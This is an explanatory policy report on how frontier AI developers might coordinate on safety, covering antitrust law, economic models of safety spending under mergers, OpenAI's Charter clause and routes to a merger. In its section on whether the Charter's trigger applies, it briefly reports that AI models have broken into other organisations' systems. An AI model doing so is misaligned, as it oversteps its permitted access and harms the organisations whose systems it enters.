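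### The waiver request and the lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, and said that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said he didn't expect to need one, and pointed to airlines, which can share sensitive information for safety reasons (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He also revealed that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

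The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because developers can coordinate in different ways. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw resembles the way airlines share safety information, while agreeing to release fewer models, or to release them later, is much closer to restricting output.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

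Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

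The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving an agreement. Section 1 doesn't forbid competitors from reaching similar conclusions separately, and the companies' public commitments that month covered evaluators and safety in general but set no schedule for slowing down. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work probably helps the plaintiffs more than the essays do. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, and this one gives companies a reason not to ask permission, since asking may become evidence against them.

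The Trump administration was wary of an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later described the request as digging a moat, and that AI companies were seeking a broad exemption rather than a narrow one.

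Smaller competitors and outside critics share the suspicion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A leading company does gain from an agreement that preserves its lead, whatever its motives, and that is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the terms.

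In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption for rivals that slow down together for safety, but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the Professional Engineers ruling might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If that is right, guidance could protect shared testing but probably not a joint pause.

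Congress could settle the matter. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI developers antitrust protection for some safety cooperation. But in September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said getting anything done on AI soon would be "challenging". A US waiver might not be enough, since the companies also sell in Europe, where, Constantin notes, they have nobody to ask for one.

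### What the companies are doing together

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which each used its own tests on the other's public models. Each could learn whether the other's tests found problems its own had missed. But testing models that customers already use can't prevent a dangerous one from being built. Felstead suggests the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared antitrust trouble.

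Google, OpenAI and Anthropic next plan to create a standards body for AI safety without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body is one of the safer legal forms for cooperation because courts judge standards bodies under the rule of reason. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

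Such a body could write much of a pause agreement without asking anyone to pause, by defining dangerous capabilities, choosing the tests and setting the thresholds for resuming work. Each company could then decide for itself to stop when a model failed a test, or a government could turn the standards into law. But three leading companies would be writing rules for themselves and their smaller rivals, and without government oversight they might choose standards that never require them to stop.

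### Does a pause need China?

Anthropic's June offer required developers in several countries to stop together. In November, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that safe AI is possible. The two positions are consistent if he thinks no one could verify an international pause in time, but that would explain only why he considers a pause infeasible, not why he considers it undesirable.

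Amodei prefers to set a slower pace in democratic countries, seek whatever coordination with China is possible, and keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want almost the reverse. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would meanwhile try to slow China down, which Westover says could include sabotage.

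Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much extra time safety needs. Amodei hopes a year or two will be enough, but Lifland expects it to take many years. If American developers would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese developers in 18, the Americans could take six extra months without being overtaken. For them to take an extra year, China would have to slow down by a quarter. Two extra years would require China to slow down by half, and five by three quarters.

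Even Amodei's year or two therefore depends on slowing China considerably. A slower pace in the United States would slow China somewhat, since Chinese developers learn from American models, and chip restrictions could slow it more. These measures seem much less likely to gain five years without China's agreement.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about what the United States can do alone, because the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies used 15% of their computing power for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much for that research. But if three American companies split their share equally and China pooled its share in a single project, each American company would have less than the Chinese project. Parrack considers this objection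 and the possibility that chip restrictions fail.

An international agreement also has problems. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and doubts that the race can slow down. Leicht thinks halting and later resuming from a weaker position would be a blunder. Lifland would accept some of that risk, hoping that a real American pause would make China more willing to negotiate. Amodei's plan avoids that risk but gives China less evidence that the United States would ever stop.

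## Would fewer developers do more safety research?

Two companies that merge no longer need an agreement to restrain each other. Supporters of consolidation also expect the remaining companies to do more safety research. With fewer rivals, each would bear more of the harm from a catastrophe, or gain more from preventing one, and would take this into account.

In simple models, fewer developers would do more safety research. But a merged company would still count only its own losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Studies of other industries have found mixed results on whether mergers raise research spending. Subsidies or shared research could also increase safety work without a merger.

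### Two developers instead of three

In an online discussion, someone asked whether humanity would be safer if OpenAI, perhaps with the US government's help, took over Anthropic by force. They thought not, partly because they trusted OpenAI's leaders less and partly because other companies would keep racing. Another participant replied that having two competitors instead of three would help in itself, because each would be at least 1.5 times as likely to win and so would gain more from investing in safety. They added that two companies could coordinate more easily than three.

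The figure of 1.5 is a one-in-two chance of winning divided by a one-in-three chance. It matters most for safety research that a company keeps private, which makes only that company's AI safer and so helps only if the company wins. Suppose a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and a discovery would make its AI 10 percentage points less likely to cause one. The discovery is worth 3.3 to a company with a one-in-three chance of winning and 5 to a company with a one-in-two chance. If the discovery costs 4, only the company with the one-in-two chance would pay for it.

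The figure of "at least" 1.5 times is too strong, though. If two of three equal companies merge and keep their combined chances, the merged company has a two-in-three chance of winning. The third company's chance is still one in three, so it has no new reason to invest. If five equal companies are racing, removing one makes each of the others only 1.25 times as likely to win.

The point about coordination is easier to accept. If each company has an 80% chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, two companies will both keep it 64% of the time, and three will all keep it 51%.

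Gan's race model supports the argument, though it covers how fast labs go, not how much they spend on safety. With two labs instead of three, each counts half of the danger its own research adds, up from a third. A lab's private gain from arriving a month earlier falls only slightly, from 2.75% to 2.5% of its expected payoff. Most of the model's slowdown therefore comes from labs counting more of the danger they add.

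### When everyone can use the research

If a company publishes a better way to detect deception by AI systems, whichever company wins will have a safer AI. The publishing company's own chance of winning then matters much less. But each company has a reason to wait for the others to do the research.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what a merger would change. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is everyone's total spending on safety research. Three developers each stand to lose 100, and each funds more research as long as another unit lowers its own expected loss by more than the unit costs. The ninth unit lowers the risk from 11.1% to 10%, which cuts each developer's expected loss by 1.1. A tenth would cut it by only 0.9, so no developer funds it. In general, spending stops when the risk falls to one divided by the square root of the largest amount that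 any single decision-maker stands to lose.

| Who decides | Stands to lose | Total spending | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate developers | 100 each | 9 | 10% |
| Two merge, one stays outside | 200 and 100 | 13.1 | 7.1% |
| All three merge | 300 | 16.3 | 5.8% |
| Society as a whole | 30,000 | 172 | 0.6% |

A merged company takes into account the losses of all the companies that joined it, but not the public's losses. Even a single company with no rivals would spend about a tenth of what society would choose to spend on safety research.

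A merger of two companies also lets the third stop paying for safety research. Once the risk is 7.1%, another unit of research would reduce the outsider's expected loss by only 0.5, which is less than the unit costs. If the three had been splitting the cost equally, the merger would raise the two companies' combined spending and expected losses from 26 to 27.3 and lower the outsider's from 13 to 7.1. Two companies therefore wouldn't merge just to reduce their spending and losses, although all three would gain by merging together.

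*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same gap between private and public losses in a model of two players deciding when to deploy a dangerous AI. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is 90% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. A player that counts only its own losses deploys if success is worth more than 22, but counting both players' losses raises that threshold to 33. A merger would close this gap, but neither threshold includes losses to anyone else.

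*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does include them. It calculates that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28%, and calls the world's underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". The problem also arises with harms short of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't.

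### Doubts about the assumptions

The illustration counts a catastrophe only as a loss to the company, but it could also kill the company's leaders. Suppose a leader stands to lose 100, of which 90 is their own life and family and 10 is the business. Merging with an identical company doubles only the business loss, so the leader now stands to lose 110, and the risk falls only from 10% to 9.5%. The internalisation argument is therefore weakest for human extinction and stronger for disasters that would ruin a company but leave its owners alive.

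If a developer cares more about winning than about safety, it could also use the savings from a merger to go faster, and even successful safety research might tempt it to speed up. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when a rule makes them all do more safety work, and also when safety research becomes 25% more productive. In the second case, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would fall to 63% if the labs didn't speed up.

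Whether two research teams do more together or apart may also depend on how much their work overlaps. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If they try unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. If they unknowingly do the same work, it is still 30%. A merged company that closed one team and gave its budget to the other might raise the remaining team's chance to 40%, which is better than duplicated work but worse than two unrelated approaches.

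Denicolò and Polo, in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation*, show that a merger is more likely to help when the companies' projects are highly correlated and extra money keeps producing results. Some safety work probably fits this description, such as building similar tests for the same dangerous abilities. But nobody knows which approach to aligning superintelligence will work, if any, which is a reason to keep several independent teams.

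Finally, rivals can give a company a reason to be safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several businesses that rent the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally makes these businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The AI's developer may invest too little, even though it has no rivals, because it can't charge for all the benefit of its safety work. The paper covers ordinary accidents, not catastrophes, and the competition is among a developer's customers, so it doesn't directly test a merger of developers.

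### Mergers and research in other industries

Economists have studied how mergers affect research, though rarely safety research. *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025) reviews two opposing effects. A company can win customers from a rival by improving its products, so it has less reason to improve them after buying that rival. But research findings also leak to rivals, and a merged company has more reason to do research because it keeps more of the benefit.

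The effect of a merger on safety work may depend on the kind of work. Making a chatbot more reliable may win customers from competitors, so a merger would weaken a developer's incentive to do it. But a merger would strengthen the incentive to produce a published method for supervising superintelligence, because that would help every developer.

Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026) models a merger that reduces three firms to two, assuming that no research leaks and the merger brings no savings. After the merger, the merged company, its rival or both may try harder to invent new products, depending on how similar the products are and how much research costs.

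The evidence that Lefouili and Madio collect is also mixed:

| Industry | Mergers studied | Effect on research or investment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Largest drug makers, 1998–2004 | Merged companies spent less on research and had fewer new patents |
| Drugs and biotechnology | 1988–2001 | No clear effect on research growth after allowing for which companies were likely to merge |
| Mobile networks | Estimated average merger from four operators to three | Investment per operator up 19%, but customers' bills up 16% |
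| Hard drives | Two mergers in 2012 that left three makers out of five | Research spending up, patents down, citations per patent up |
| LCD screens | 4,803 simulated mergers | About a third of those leaving at least two companies raised the incentive to invest, as did about 95% of those leaving one |

The fall in hard-drive patents may mean that the companies stopped duplicating each other's work. But another study of that industry found that the incentive to innovate rises sharply when a monopoly gains one or two competitors, and changes little after a fourth company enters. This conflicts with the LCD result and suggests that a merger among only three leading developers could weaken the incentive considerably.

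Some of the clearest evidence against mergers comes from drug companies. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that research and patenting fell substantially after European mergers, both at the merged companies and at their rivals. At the rivals, they fell by more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma. D'Annunzio and colleagues' model can't produce a fall in both groups, which shows that these models leave out a lot.

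A study of airline mergers may offer a closer parallel, because it measured the quality of service instead of research. After two large American mergers, passengers got more direct routes where the merging airlines hadn't competed before, and less direct ones where they had. Frontier developers compete for many of the same customers, so a merger might likewise make their products less reliable.

The mergers studied may look better than the average proposed merger, because regulators block or alter the ones that worry them most. Companies that merge also differ from those that don't, and few studies follow merged companies long enough to measure the full effect on innovation.

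The studies also treat less innovation as bad, though it might be good in AI. AI Impacts argues that if progress could be catastrophic, mergers between competitors are good because they slow it down. It considers mergers between a company and its suppliers bad, because an independent supplier, such as a chip maker, could refuse to help a reckless developer. But a merged company that cut all its research equally would also do less safety work. Studies of total research spending can't show which projects an AI company would cut.

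More direct evidence would come from comparing AI companies' safety spending before and after a change in competition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that such studies were lacking. It expected competition to reduce safety spending, based on theory and on evidence from industries with high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and strong network effects, which the AI industry may resemble.

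### Where the money could come from

A developer can commit to more safety research without merging. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. A year later, Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also compares taking such computing power from customers with taking it from capabilities research, and shows when a developer would give up less by choosing each.

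Cutting capabilities research to make room for safety research delays better models and the day when the company can turn its research computers over to customers. In Gan's main case, capabilities research is still the better source of computing power if customers would get less than 63.5% of the company's computing power once development is finished. Above that share, the computing power should come from customers. The answer also depends on how much a company already spends on research, because a company that spends a lot can cut some of it with little delay. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that the computing power should come from capabilities research even if customers could use everything freed when development ends.

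Gan also finds that developers should give safety research a larger share of their computing power early on, relative to customers, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Relying on a merger could delay that research, since regulators and shareholders could take months to approve one.

### Liability, subsidies and shared research

Several policies could make developers internalise more of the benefit of safety research while they stay separate. The illustration gives a rough way to compare them with a merger:

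| Arrangement | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three developers act separately | 10% |
| Two merge, or a government pays half of all safety spending | 7.1% |
| All three merge, or a government pays two thirds, or the three share every cost equally | 5.8% |
| A joint insurer has to cover losses of 3,000 | 1.8% |
| Society chooses | 0.6% |

Unlike a merger, liability makes a company pay for harm to other people. But if the 100 that each developer stands to lose in a catastrophe is everything it has, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent one. Liability should work better for smaller accidents, and the safety work done to avoid those might also help prevent larger ones. Minimum safety standards don't depend on a company's ability to pay for damage. In Tsoy's model they raise safety investment, although very strict ones reduce profits and could drive a developer out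 of the market.

**Compulsory insurance.** *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research is especially likely to be underfunded, because a developer pays for it upfront and others share the results. If the law made developers insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, the insurer would have a reason to fund research that makes all of them safer, in effect forcing the companies into a joint research venture. But to reach the 1.8% in the table, the insurer would need enough money to pay for losses ten times as large as the developers' own.

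In the illustration, a government subsidy covering half the cost of safety research would achieve as much as a merger of two developers. To reach society's preferred risk by subsidy alone, the government would have to pay 299/300 of the cost, so it might as well fund the research directly. A subsidy could also go to the wrong work, because some safety research makes models more capable too, and companies would have a reason to relabel other projects as safety.

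A general subsidy, such as cheaper computing power, is riskier. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, 2023) find that its effect depends on whether more computing power improves safety or performance faster. In many cases they favour subsidising the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will compromise less on safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner on average, but can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the size of the market. Dziuda told the University of Chicago that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

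**Shared research.** Developers could fund a joint safety laboratory and publish what it finds. If the three split the costs equally, each pays only a third of the cost of any further research, so each wants to continue until the risk is 5.8%, the same level as if all three merged. They would need a binding contract, because any one of them would save money by leaving and reading the published results. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from pooling resources, but a joint laboratory wouldn't require anyone to release fewer products, so it should be easier to defend in court than a joint pause.

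Gan considers a much more radical form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes its capabilities research too. In the model, no lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies would probably publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. A lab that shared only safety findings would avoid much of this danger. It could also make Chinese models safer, which a merger between American companies would not do by itself.

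## How could two frontier developers merge?

A merger would put both companies' training under one board, whereas a joint laboratory would leave each developer in charge of its own. No two leading developers have ever merged. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival got close to building AGI first. In 2023, OpenAI's board raised the idea of a merger with Anthropic.

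Today a merger between two leading developers would probably take a year or more, largely because of competition law, and they would have to keep competing until it closed. Other ways of combining could be faster, but most would leave the companies still partly competing or need a government to force them together.

### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI wrote in its Charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for safety precautions. The company said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

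Such a promise could make the leader more careful. In the 2013 race model, with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If the second team is 0.1 behind and the third is 0.4 behind, the chance of disaster is 90%. If the second team then drops out, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%, even before the second team gives the leader any help.

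The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A small change in a forecast could decide whether a project qualifies. If a project has a 30% chance of succeeding this year and, failing that, a 30% chance next year, its chance over two years is 51%. At 29% a year, the two-year chance is just under 50%.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so several important questions have no answer:

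- Who counts as safety-conscious? The Charter sets no test, such as a minimum share of spending on safety or a good record in outside evaluations.
- Who judges? OpenAI would presumably do it, but a company has an obvious interest in finding its rival's safety work inadequate.
- What does assisting mean? It could be as little as sharing safety research or as much as handing over models, staff and computers. Tech Brew describes it as OpenAI donating its resources to the rival.

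### What became of the promise

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI when Microsoft negotiated its first investment in the company, in 2019. According to a New Yorker article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, he gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei later said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". This account relies heavily on Amodei's notes and memory.

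OpenAI could still have stopped competing by itself. But Microsoft could have vetoed a merger, the fullest kind of assistance, and it had a financial reason to do so. This was hard to reconcile with the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm. Lawfare quotes a passage from the agreement that puts the company's duty to its mission and the Charter's principles ahead of making a profit.

OpenAI came closest to a merger in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, its board approached Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, about combining the two companies. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* cites a person with direct knowledge of the approach, which was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman as chief executive. The approach "didn't get very far", according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. Amodei turned down both the job and the merger, according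 to a Reuters report described in a Chinese-language article, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026).

This was probably not an attempt to carry out the stop-and-assist clause. The board needed a new chief executive within days, and the reports give no sign that it thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. The episode does show that a board can open merger talks quickly but may have little to offer, since most of OpenAI's staff were soon threatening to leave.

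OpenAI nearly dropped the clause when it restructured in 2025. Its first proposal didn't mention the Charter, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new public benefit corporation adopt it. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group adds that the commitment isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

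On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) notes that the principles don't mention stepping aside for another project. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects OpenAI to work with other developers on safety problems sometimes, but a company can do that and still compete. The first principle is to resist letting AI consolidate power "in the hands of the few", which OpenAI could cite as a reason not to merge. Altman also promises to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but doesn't explain what happened to the Charter.

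The Charter probably still applies. It was on OpenAI's website on 24 June, two months after the new principles appeared, and in September Not For Private Gain wrote that the company's agreements with the attorneys general still require it to follow the Charter. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI formally dropped the Charter, but they would find it much harder to make the company help a particular rival, because the clause is vague. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it stands by the commitment, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

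### Does the trigger already apply?

One can reasonably argue that OpenAI should already be helping Anthropic. People who left OpenAI over disagreements about safety founded Anthropic, so it is the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious project. AGI, which the Charter defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, may also be close. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (November 2026) that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. Someone with that view could easily put Anthropic's chance of success within two years above 50%.

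But the clause also requires the other project to be close to AGI "before we do", and OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and is three points behind it on another index.

It also isn't clear whether "success" means building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least one of three equal, independent companies builds AGI within two years. Each then has a 54% chance of building it in that time, but only a 30% chance of being first. If success means building it at all, all three pass the threshold, and if all three had signed the clause, each would have to stop and help the others. If success means being first, none of them passes, because a company would have to be first in about 56% of the cases where anyone succeeds.

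The timing condition may already hold, but it is hard to show that Anthropic will get there before OpenAI. OpenAI could also dispute that Anthropic is careful enough, since Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems too. The clause works best when one careful company is clearly ahead and gives much less guidance in a close race.

### Ways to combine

OpenAI and Anthropic could combine in several ways short of a full merger. The times below are rough estimates.

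| Route | Effect on the race between the two | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger | Ends it, if the merged company keeps one frontier training programme | A year or more |
| Takeover | The same, if the staff stay | A year or more, and longer if the target resists |
| Exchange of shares | Weakens it, depending on the size of the stakes | Months |
| Joint venture | Ends it for the work the venture does | Months to two years |
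| Handing over staff and models | Ends it, if the company handing them over stops training | Days to months |
| Government-forced merger | Ends it for every company included | Days in an emergency, or years if Congress or the courts are involved |

A full merger or takeover is the simplest option to understand, but signing one wouldn't automatically end the race between the two developers. Two teams inside one company can still compete for computers and credit, so the company's leaders would have to choose between the teams' plans. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but it already owned both, so it didn't need a competitor's consent or a regulator's approval.

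A takeover can start without the target's agreement. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* recounts Elon Musk's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2025, which OpenAI's board rejected. Anthropic would be even harder to take over, because someone who bought every publicly traded share would still lack a majority of the general votes. A hostile buyer might also lose the researchers it was paying for. If they started a new company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, the number of competitors wouldn't fall.

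**Exchange of shares.** If two companies swap shares, each profits when the other wins. Suppose each gives the other 10% of its shares. A company that wins keeps 90% of its prize, and if it loses, it gets 10% of its rival's. The gain from winning instead of losing is then 80% of the prize instead of all of it. Putting these payoffs into the 2013 race model, with two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and nobody knowing any capability, gives:

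| Share of each company swapped | Gain from winning instead of losing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of the prize | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 44% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One third | 33% | 0% |

The last row is too optimistic for real companies, which know a lot about each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the same swap still leaves a 42% chance of disaster. The calculation also assumes that leaders care only about money. A leader who wants the credit for building superintelligence, or doesn't trust a rival to control it, would still have a reason to race.

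A one-way stake reduces the incentive to race for only one of the two companies. Google gains if Anthropic does well, so Google has slightly less reason to race against it, but Anthropic gains nothing from Google's success. The stake also has to be large to make much difference. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking before it went public, Google's latest $10 billion investment would buy only 0.5% of the company.

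Two developers could form a joint venture, a company they both own, to train their most capable models, while still selling competing products based on those models. Each parent would have to promise not to train frontier models of its own, because otherwise the venture would just add another competitor.

An example from the space industry shows how a government might treat such a plan. In May 2005, Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced a joint venture to launch US government satellites. The Federal Trade Commission thought it would harm competition, but allowed it with conditions because the Defense Department said the national security benefits were greater. The venture began work in December 2006, 19 months after the announcement, and at the current pace of AI, developers would produce several generations of models in that time.

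**One developer could hand its staff and models to the other.** This is the closest match to what OpenAI promised in 2018. It could also happen very quickly. In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff within days of Altman's dismissal. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* calls this an apparent "de facto acquisition" and asks whether regulators would challenge a merger that involved only a company's staff. In 2024, after Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, Britain's competition authority treated the hiring as a merger but cleared it.

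Researchers can refuse to move, and transferring models is complicated when someone else has rights to them. A long-standing provision would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison found that this provision appeared to end on 27 April 2026. A safer project that received OpenAI's most advanced models might therefore have to share them with Microsoft.

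**A government could force developers to merge.** It could include every developer in its territory, so this is the only route that might end the race between all the American companies at once. It can also be fast. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged over a weekend for the bank UBS to take over its failing rival, Credit Suisse. An emergency decree let the banks skip a shareholder vote, and the deal closed in June.

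The US president probably has less freedom to do this. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the leading AI companies could cost trillions of dollars. Officials are more likely to press the companies to combine by offering contracts or threatening regulation.

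### Getting past merger review

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. It covers purchases of shares as well as of whole companies, so a large exchange of shares could violate it too. Companies planning a big deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the companies must supply it and wait again. An agency that still objects can ask a court to block the deal. A serious investigation often takes about a year, and a trial adds months.

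US antitrust agencies would almost certainly conduct a serious investigation of a merger between two leading developers. They measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under guidelines they adopted in 2023, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Nathan Lambert counts four substantive providers of closed models. If each had a quarter of the market, the total would be 2,500, and a merger of two would raise it by 1,250 points, to 3,750. The companies could argue that open-weight models belong in the same market, which would lower the figures, but probably not enough to avoid the presumption of harm.

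Safety might be a weak defence. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court said that a merger that harms competition is unlawful even if it may be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The agencies also consider whether a merger would reduce innovation. Many supporters of consolidation want it to do so, and a government lawyer could use their argument as evidence against the merger.

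The review also creates a timing problem. Until a deal closes, the two companies must operate as independent competitors, so they couldn't agree to delay a training run while they waited. Such an agreement could raise the same legal problems as a joint pause. If the leading developer is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability, a merger that takes 12 months to approve would not slow it down before it gets there.

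The agencies may allow a competitor to buy a company that is about to fail and has no other buyer, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in that position. Their merger would have a better chance with strong support from another part of the government, as in the satellite case, or Congress could pass a law allowing it. Even then, the companies would probably need approval in Europe and Britain, which review mergers between American companies that do business there.

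### Obstacles to a deal

The companies would first have to agree on what each is worth. 新智元 reports that in October 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for $2 trillion. No buyer could easily pay that much in cash, so the companies would probably exchange shares. At those valuations, Anthropic's investors would own about 59% of the merged company and OpenAI's about 41%.

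Anthropic's listing on 19 November makes merger terms harder to fix, because its share price now changes daily. For a company worth $2 trillion, a rise like the 15.9% that followed its announcement of a training delay would add more than $300 billion. If that happened during a year-long review, Anthropic's shareholders might demand a larger share of the merged company. They can also sue if they think the board accepted too little. The co-founders control most of the general votes, so a merger would need their support.

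Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation 26%, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, though later fundraising may have reduced both stakes. If each share carried one vote, the two together could approve or block a merger. Each would hold only about 11% of the merged company.

The nonprofit would also have to consider its power over OpenAI's directors and its right to halt a model's release. It could lose both unless the merger agreement preserved them. OpenAI must give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of any change of control, and the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the deal. They might reasonably object to one that removed safeguards they had negotiated only a year earlier.

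Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which invested in the two developers, are rivals in cloud computing. All three would own shares in the merged company, and each would want to sell it computing services. Google would also own part of a company with more reason to compete with Google DeepMind. The merged company would still owe Anthropic's minimum payments for computing, even if it didn't need the computers, unless suppliers agreed to new terms.

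The two chief executives may be the hardest people to persuade. At a summit in India in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited the technology leaders on stage to join hands and raise them. Most did, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, each raised a fist instead. By October, OpenAI had also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by counting the full value of sales made through cloud companies. Anthropic replied that it followed standard accounting rules.

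A merged company would also need one person to make the final decision about training. After dismissing Altman in 2023, OpenAI's board proposed giving Amodei that job, but he declined. Altman and Amodei now each run a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and at least one of them would have to give up control.

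## What new dangers would consolidation bring?

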